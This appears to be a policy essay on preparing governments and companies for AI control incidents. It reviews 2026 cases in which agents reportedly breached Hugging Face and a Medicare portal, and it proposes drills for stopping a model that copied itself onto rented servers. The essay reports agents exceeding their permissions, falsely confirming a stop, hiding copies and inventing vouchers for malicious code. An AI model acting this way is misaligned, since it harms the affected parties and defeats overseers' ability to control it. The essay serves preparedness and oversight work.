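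Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Some employees therefore had the information seven weeks before the alert, but the company lacked a reliable way to get it to people who could stop the tests. Somani and colleagues had described this escalation gap a year earlier, although here it occurred within one company. The resumed tests also illustrate Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting restrictions too soon.

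OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The last of these addresses nearly the same gap as the missing pause authority in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This rule comes close to a FEMA capability target because it specifies a task and a timeframe, and OpenAI could test it in a drill.

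The rule works only if an alert starts the clock in time. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, leaving plenty of time for a 30-minute decision. However, OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring for the later investigation, so success on this case is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one.

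Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI was still running them.

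Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* (2026) reports that safety guardrails blocked the company's requests to proprietary AI models for help with the forensic work, so it used a Chinese model instead. Blocking such requests makes sense when the person asking might be the attacker, but here it hindered the victim. RAND's players wanted AI experts on call but did not report needing permission for those experts to use the best tools.

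Much of this chronology depends on OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped the company validate its findings. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the alert on 19 July, which matter most for judging detection.

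### Eighty-three days to an email

The other incident began earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released.

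| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
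| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

The incident went undetected for 54 of the 83 days before the email. OpenAI found it only because it had begun reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian agencies had not noticed anything. The other 29 days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident. A law requiring the company to report the incident on the day it knew would have removed only those 29 days.

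OpenAI sent its notice to a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They rated the impact as low and handled the incident as an ordinary software fault for several days. On 19 September an adviser to the responsible minister asked by text message whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute, and nobody had.

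This was more a performance gap than a missing capability. The agency had an inbox, analysts who could confirm the weakness and executives who could close the portal. It apparently lacked a rule that a message about an AI agent acting without authorisation should go to more people than a message about a faulty web page. Even a tabletop exercise could have revealed this if the facilitator had given the email to the person who checks the inbox instead of to a minister.

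Officials also depended on OpenAI to understand what had happened. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the minister for government services said that until the technical briefing, which came 12 days after the email, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

The incident also exposed a gap in authority. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they could choose whether to report such incidents, and that both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. HeadTopics' news summary *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the access broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally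 reported a crime.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The prime minister went further, promising a reporting duty and a regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders can't check which failures led to which recommendations.

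Existing reporting deadlines elsewhere are much shorter than 29 days. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's voluntary code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law sets 72 hours for safety incidents. These rules might not have covered an agent that read health statistics, because it injured nobody and disrupted very little. If a reporting rule covers only severe harm, governments will not hear about the minor incidents that could warn them of worse ones.

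### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The table sets the main gaps from the games beside those from the planning studies and the two incidents.

| Gap | Games | Planning studies | Incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what an AI has done | Yes | Yes | Yes; Australian officials relied on OpenAI |
| Getting a company's warning to the right people | Yes, as requests for contacts and playbooks | Yes, as missing thresholds and reporting duties | Yes |
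| Identifying whose AI is responsible | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes, for several days |
| Settling who may order a stop | Rarely | Yes | Yes, within OpenAI |
| Removing the threat before restarting | Not reported | Yes | Yes, within OpenAI |
| Stopping an AI on machines its developer does not control | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Telling the public which machines to leave alone | Yes | Not reported | Not tested |
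| Noticing that safeguards are weakening through routine use | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
| Giving a victim's investigators access to capable AI tools | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

The first three gaps appear in every column. All three concern information, and a government could work on them without settling how dangerous AI will become. They also look different in practice from how players described them. Players wanted relationships with AI companies, but HeadTopics reports that OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, about a week before the email. If so, the warning went to a public inbox even though OpenAI already had high-level contact with the government.

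Some gaps appear in only one kind of evidence because of how people looked for them. Two groups of RAND's players thought about frightened civilians because their scenario put robots in the streets. Carlucci and colleagues found slow decay because they traced working routines over months, which no two-hour game can do. A commercial product's safety rules blocked a real victim's forensic requests, and a scenario writer would have had to know both the product and the victim's situation very well to invent that problem.

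The agreement between games and planning studies is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because RAND produced many of the games and two of the studies. Mengesha and colleagues also drew some of the functions on their list from earlier response plans, including RAND's, so they were likely to find some of the same needs. The incidents are a better independent check because nobody designed them to make a point about preparedness.

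### Why the incidents say little about a worse case

Whether either incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. Somani and colleagues include cases where human oversight fails to constrain an AI adequately, which would cover the Hugging Face breach. Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI regained control by stopping the tests and quarantining the model most responsible. This response was expensive for the company, which delayed other training, but it required no emergency powers or help from foreign governments.

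Containment was easy because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. Services Australia had an even easier task because it only had to close a website used mostly by researchers. Neither response tested the targeted shutdown that every Robot Insurgency group asked for, which would involve machines with many different owners, so their success is not evidence that such a shutdown could be done.

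The agents also had fairly limited aims. At Hugging Face they were looking for answers to a test, and an employee there told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution. An AI trying to avoid shutdown might hide its activity or prepare copies to restart later. Responders would then face the escalation and removal problems that Gruetzemacher describes, and OpenAI's experience provides almost no practice in handling them.

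The failures are more informative than the successes, though they also need careful interpretation. A warning took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office when nobody was resisting, which is reason to doubt that one would get there in minutes during an attack. But staff had marked this warning as low impact. A hospital without power would have got the prime minister's attention much sooner, so the nine days are probably a poor estimate of how slowly Australia would react to an obvious catastrophe. They are a better guide to the early hours of an incident that still looks minor.

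The evidence also includes only two cases, both from the same developer and the same summer. The discoveries were linked, since OpenAI found the Medicare access while searching records of billions of agent runs because of the Hugging Face case. The evidence would not include an incident at a company that never conducted such a search, or one in which the AI had concealed what it did.

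## How could the sequence be run for a response that does not yet exist?

OpenAI stopped a model on its own machines in 2026, but stopping one on somebody else's would be harder. Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers at 02:40 on a Saturday that its unreleased model is running on 40 servers rented from a hosting firm. Nobody at the company rented them. She does not know whether a thief took the model or the model copied itself, and she cannot switch the servers off.

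HSEEP has no procedure for inventing a response to such an event. The sequence below is a proposal that uses HSEEP's exercises, targets and improvement plans for that purpose. It adds a stage for checking what players believed, and it gives building a fixed place between the workshop and the first drill. **The company, the hosting firm, and every time and result in the example are fictional.**

| Step | Begin when | Product | Proceed or return | Sign of failure |
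|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Developers, hosting firms and agencies will send people who know their present powers | A sheet of powers, contacts and unknowns | Proceed when a document or a named person supports each power; otherwise invite whoever is missing | Speakers say what "would" happen and cannot show how |
| Game | The sheet is ready and the players hold the relevant jobs | A log of what players tried and could not do | Proceed when the log contains specific failed actions; otherwise change the players or scenario and replay | Every entry says "better coordination" |
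| Check | Each log entry describes a need | Gap records | Send confirmed needs to a workshop, drop needs that somebody already meets, and take unclear ones back to the players | Analysts confirm every entry |
| Workshop | Analysts have confirmed a need, and participants can commit staff or money | A target, an owner and a date | Proceed when the owner accepts; return to the check if participants dispute the need | The owner is "all stakeholders" |
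| Build | The owner has the money and authority | A working procedure, tool, agreement or legal power | Drill as soon as staff can attempt the task; return to the workshop if the design cannot work | A new plan, but nobody who can carry it out |
| Drill | Staff have a written procedure and a standard to meet | Measured times and a list of faults | Proceed after staff meet the target twice, once at night; otherwise repair and repeat | Staff pass only when they know the drill is coming |
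| Functional exercise | Each separate function has passed its drill | A reconstruction of decisions across organisations | Proceed if players had the authority they needed; otherwise return to the workshop | Controllers invent an approval to keep play moving |
| Full-scale exercise | The functional exercise went well, and controllers have their own way to stop everything | Evidence of how people and machines perform together | Repeat when the technology changes; send each fault back to the step that can fix it | Responders declare success while a copy is still running |

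Each need can move through these steps at its own pace. Staff may be drilling a telephone procedure while lawyers are still working on the legal power to order a shutdown.

### Finding out who can already do what

The seminar brings together the AI company's head of security, the hosting firm's night manager, an official from the national cyber agency and a lawyer. They try to answer the questions that Mengesha and colleagues asked about a model on rented computers, and someone writes down the ones they can't answer.

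They can also discuss a recent document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. NIST is the federal standards institute and the NSA is the signals intelligence agency. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of artificial intelligence because a recent executive order directs agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

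The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if an attacker caused it, for instance by hiding commands in text that the agent reads. The engineer cannot tell at 02:40 whether an attacker was involved. If her company's emergency procedure covers only control incidents, her colleagues may spend the first hour arguing about the definition. Participants in the seminar should therefore agree to make the same call to the hosting firm whether a thief or the model caused the incident.

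The hosting firm has less guidance than the AI company. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to the article, about half of the recent incidents at four AI developers reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga has a commercial interest in customers worrying about such incidents, but the criticism fits this case. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties, but this helps only if someone at the hosting firm responds.

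### Letting the players fail

In the game, the AI company, the hosting firm and the cyber agency play themselves. A fourth team controls whatever is using the servers, and the referee does not tell the other teams what it is. Players may propose any action, but before it takes effect they have to say who would do it, under what authority, with what tool and how quickly.

In the first run, the company persuades the hosting firm to delete all 40 servers at 04:10. This stops the model on those servers but also destroys the records of where it sent copies. At 05:00 another hosting firm reports a copy of the same model, and nobody knows how many more firms to call.

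In the second run, the players ask the firm to cut the servers' network connections and keep their disks. The night engineer can do both, but neither he nor the agency knows whether he may give one customer's data to another company.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend preserving model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and computing environments as far as investigators need them. A developer can do that on its own machines, but on rented servers it depends on the owner. The players recognised the problem after destroying the evidence themselves. They might never have recognised it if a facilitator had only asked them to discuss "shutdown".

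The evaluator logs the specific problem, such as "We asked for the disks and the firm did not know if it could hand them over", rather than a general recommendation such as "improve evidence sharing".

### Checking each gap outside the room

Suppose the log has nine entries. A lawyer, a cloud engineer and an official who knows the existing emergency services then spend two weeks trying to prove the players wrong. They find that somebody can already meet three of the needs. They confirm four and mark two as unclear because the lawyer needs a formal opinion. This is the complete record for one of the four:

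| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Need | At any hour, get a developer's warning to someone at the hosting firm who can suspend a customer's servers, and let that person check that it is genuine |
| When it arose | Saturday, 03:05, 25 minutes after the engineer recognised the model |
| What players tried | They emailed the firm's address for reporting abuse, then telephoned its sales line |
| What stopped them | An automatic reply promised an answer in two working days; the night engineer, when they reached him, suspected a fraud |
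| Law and contracts | The firm's terms allow it to suspend servers that someone is using unlawfully; nothing sets a deadline for acting on a stranger's warning |
| Technology | The night engineer can suspend all 40 servers in about five minutes |
| Existing services | The cyber agency has a 24-hour desk, but it has night numbers for only four of the ten largest hosting firms and no agreed way to vouch for a caller |
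| Type of gap | Absent capability: nobody has the job of keeping the numbers and confirming who is calling |
| What would overturn this finding | An industry contact scheme that the analysts missed |
| Temporary measure | Developers exchange night numbers with the hosting firms they already use |
| Proposed owner | The head of the cyber agency's 24-hour desk |
| Next step | A workshop on 12 March |

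The analysts looked at law, technology and services separately because fixing one may not fix another. Here the firm already has the technology and enough contractual power to suspend the servers, so buying a new shutdown tool would waste money. If the problem had been recorded only as "unable to shut down servers", the workshop participants might have bought one.

They should also show the record to hosting firms that did not play, because a firm may have a working emergency number that its representative had never needed to know.

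### From a need to a target

At the workshop, the hosting firms, developers and cyber agency turn the confirmed need into a capability target, with a critical task, an impact and a timeframe:

**Within 30 minutes of a developer's report, at any hour, connect the developer to someone who can suspend servers at each of 10 hosting firms.**

They need a reason for choosing 30 minutes. Suppose the model's files take up one terabyte (8,000 gigabits), and the fastest connection out of the rented servers carries one gigabit per second. Copying the model to another firm would take:

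8,000 ÷ 1 = 8,000 seconds, or about 133 minutes

If copying starts when the engineer recognises the model, the participants can divide up that time. They allow 30 minutes for the company to decide to report, 30 to reach the firm, 20 for the firm to check the warning and 5 to suspend the servers. That makes 85 minutes, with 48 to spare.

With a connection of ten gigabits per second, the copy would take 13 minutes, so staff could meet the 30-minute target and still be too late. The hosting firm would need an automatic limit on large transfers, a small example of the circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could introduce now without much political difficulty. The workshop should record this calculation alongside the target so that engineers can revise the target when models or networks change.

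The target also leaves out everything before the report. According to TechRadar, for example, a fabricated tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A telephone list would not have shortened that delay, so detection needs its own target, measured from the first unauthorised action rather than the first phone call.

Finally, participants choose an owner. Mengesha and colleagues recommend assigning a lead institution to each type of crisis in advance and auditing its contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite research by the British policy institute Chatham House, which found that organisations built these contacts during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 rather than beforehand. In the example, the head of the 24-hour desk accepts responsibility for the list, and each hosting firm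 names two people to answer calls.

The key practices offer a partial precedent for this step. ExecutiveGov reports that they build on a workshop about AI incidents that NIST held in May 2026, about five months before publication. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how much of the text came from the workshop. Five months is a reasonable time for producing a voluntary document, but a law compelling hosting firms to act would take much longer.

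### What staff could drill now

After the workshop, the desk collects the numbers and agrees with each firm on a way to confirm a caller's identity. It can then hold a drill without waiting for the other gaps to close. At 03:00 on a Sunday, a controller sends the desk a developer's warning, marked as an exercise. Evaluators time how long staff take to reach someone at each firm with the power to suspend servers.

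They reach seven of the ten firms within 30 minutes, three short of the desk's target. Two numbers go unanswered, and one belongs to a man who left in January. The desk can fix all three faults in a week.

According to National Law Review, the key practices call for severity scoring, drills and channels for receiving outside reports. Organisations could rehearse several such functions now:

- **Receiving a warning.** An evaluator sends a realistic report to the public inbox and times how long it takes to reach a duty officer.
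- **Judging severity.** Two shifts score the same ten reports separately, then compare which ones they would have escalated.
- **Notifying the government.** The developer prepares a first notice from incomplete facts and sends it to a test address.
- **Preserving evidence.** A hosting firm suspends one of its own test servers and checks that investigators can still read the disk.
- **Withdrawing access.** Staff cancel an AI agent's passwords and permissions, then look for any that still work.

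The last of these resembles the "stand-down drill" in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The article proposes that an organisation order its agents to stop, then check that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. It also proposes that staff repeat the test with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

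An agent's reply that it has stopped is poor evidence that it has. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose screen confirms an order to stop while another agent keeps issuing instructions through a separate service. Evaluators should therefore read the logs of the systems that received those instructions. TechRadar recommends keeping such logs where the agent cannot reach them and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim. The problem may already have occurred, since Tom's Hardware mentions, without details, a startup that paused testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

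Other functions are not ready for drills. Officials can't practise a compulsory shutdown if nobody knows whether they are allowed to order one. Searching the world's rented servers for hidden copies is still a research problem, and a drill would only confirm that it is unsolved.

### Several organisations at once

Once the separate functions work, the cyber agency can hold a functional exercise with the AI company and three hosting firms. Their staffs use real telephones and make decisions in real time, but the servers exist only in the script.

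Some of the positions in DHS's 2020 doctrine are especially useful here. Simulators can play a foreign hosting firm that doesn't recognise the agency, or a hospital whose records are on the same machine as the model. A "ground truth advisor" keeps the facts of the scenario consistent. In this exercise the advisor has to know, minute by minute, where every imaginary copy is and what each organisation could have seen of it, whereas in a flood exercise most of the facts are on a map. If the script includes secret intelligence, DHS advises separate control cells for classified and unclassified material. The hosting firms' night staff will probably have no security clearance, so someone has to decide what the agency may tell them.

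The exercise should continue past the first shutdown, because Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind. At 11:00 the simulated hospital asks for its records back. The hosting firm wants to reconnect the machine, and the players have to decide what evidence would show that this is safe.

The Vanguard USA reports that the key practices already cover part of this question for developers, who should verify that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The players can use this as a checklist for their own systems, but it does not cover how a hosting firm should clear a machine that belongs to neither the developer nor the hospital. If no player has an answer, the controllers should record a new gap and leave the machine disconnected, even if this disrupts the afternoon's script.

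### A full-scale exercise without a live agent

In a full-scale exercise, the escaped AI would be simulated, but people could carry out nearly all of the response for real. The hosting firms would set aside servers that hold no customer data, and the organisers would rent them through ordinary accounts. Staff would trace those accounts, suspend the servers, copy the disks, hand them to investigators and later restore service.

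An inert program can stand in for it. The program would use computing power, send regular signals and write misleading entries in its logs. It would start another copy of itself at times the controllers set, and only on servers from a fixed list. It would contain no AI model and would delete itself at the end of the day.

This is safer than releasing a live agent, for reasons that recent tests make plain. In an evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. If each run of an exercise carried the same risk independently, the chance of at least one such action in ten runs would be:

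1 − (112 ÷ 122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57, or 57%

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off, so a well-isolated exercise should carry much less risk. But any harm would fall on people who had never agreed to take part. The Vanguard USA quotes the key practices as advising organisations to test controls with AI systems only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems", which would be hard for a hosting firm with hospitals among its customers to guarantee.

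The stand-in also makes the exercise easier to evaluate. If the controllers start six copies and responders find five, the evaluators know that responders missed one. If a live agent had hidden some of its copies, the evaluators might not know the true number.

Its weakness is that it doesn't adapt. A hostile AI might move when it noticed a search, or persuade a night engineer that the warning was a hoax. Human controllers can imitate some of this behaviour by choosing when copies start and by telephoning the engineer with a plausible story. They will still think like people, so a good result would show only that the organisations can work together against a moderately clever opponent. Developers can separately study how real agents respond to a stop order, using their own closed networks.

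DHS's doctrine supplies several of the necessary precautions. Organisers appoint a safety controller, write down the safety rules and agree in advance how they will pause or cancel the exercise if a real emergency interferes. An AI exercise needs two more:

- The controllers' means of stopping the program must be separate from the shutdown procedure they are testing. Otherwise, a failed test would leave it running.
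- Every message needs an exercise marking that outsiders cannot easily copy, and staff need another phrase that means "this is real". A genuine intruder could otherwise hide behind the exercise.

### Precedents

Cybersecurity planners have run operations-based exercises for years. In Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia organises annually, teams defend simulated networks against live attacks by other people. In GridEx, North American electricity companies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the power grid. Planners of a full-scale AI exercise could model its closed network on Locked Shields and the coordination among many companies and agencies on GridEx.

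The known AI exercises offer less. CISA's were tabletops, and the company exercises that Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) also seem to have been discussions. The stand-down drill is a proposal, and Homeland Security Newswire does not report that anyone has held one.

Planners can compare their targets with times from real responses. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute controlled those machines and its staff knew that a test was under way, so a developer and a hosting firm trying this together for the first time probably couldn't expect to do much better than an hour. That makes the workshop's 85-minute target look ambitious.

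### Should anyone wait for the game?

An impatient official could object that much of this sequence is unnecessary, because a developer does not need to play a game to learn that it should have a hosting firm's after-hours phone number. Somani and colleagues said in July 2025 that comprehensive emergency protocols could help, and by October 2026 three federal agencies were recommending drills.

The official is right about the night number. A planning team that can already state a need, name an owner and describe a test should go straight to a workshop, or to a drill if a procedure exists. HSEEP allows this because its progressive approach does not require a linear order.

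A game like RAND's takes 14 people about two hours, but under DHS's sample timeline from 2007, a discussion-based exercise takes about five months to prepare and another two to report on. If the agency waited for the report before collecting telephone numbers, it would go without them for about seven months. It should start the list on the first day, while it plans the game.

Officials may also find it easier to keep running games than to build the missing capabilities, because a game produces an interesting report without committing anyone to spend money. One safeguard would be to refuse a second game on the same scenario until at least one confirmed need from the first has an owner, a budget and a date. This rule would occasionally delay a useful game.

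The game is worth a few months of play and checking for needs that are expensive or hard to reverse. A wrong telephone number is easy to correct, but a law that lets officials shut down private servers, or a switch that manufacturers must build into every machine, could cause harm for years if its designers misunderstood the problem.

Building early can also make people better at the wrong action. If the agency had skipped the game, it would probably have drilled hosting firms to delete an escaped model as fast as possible. With practice, a firm might have cut its time from 90 minutes to 20, and so destroyed the evidence of other copies sooner. The first drills should therefore end when the developer reaches the right person, and the choice between deleting and preserving should wait until the players have tried both.
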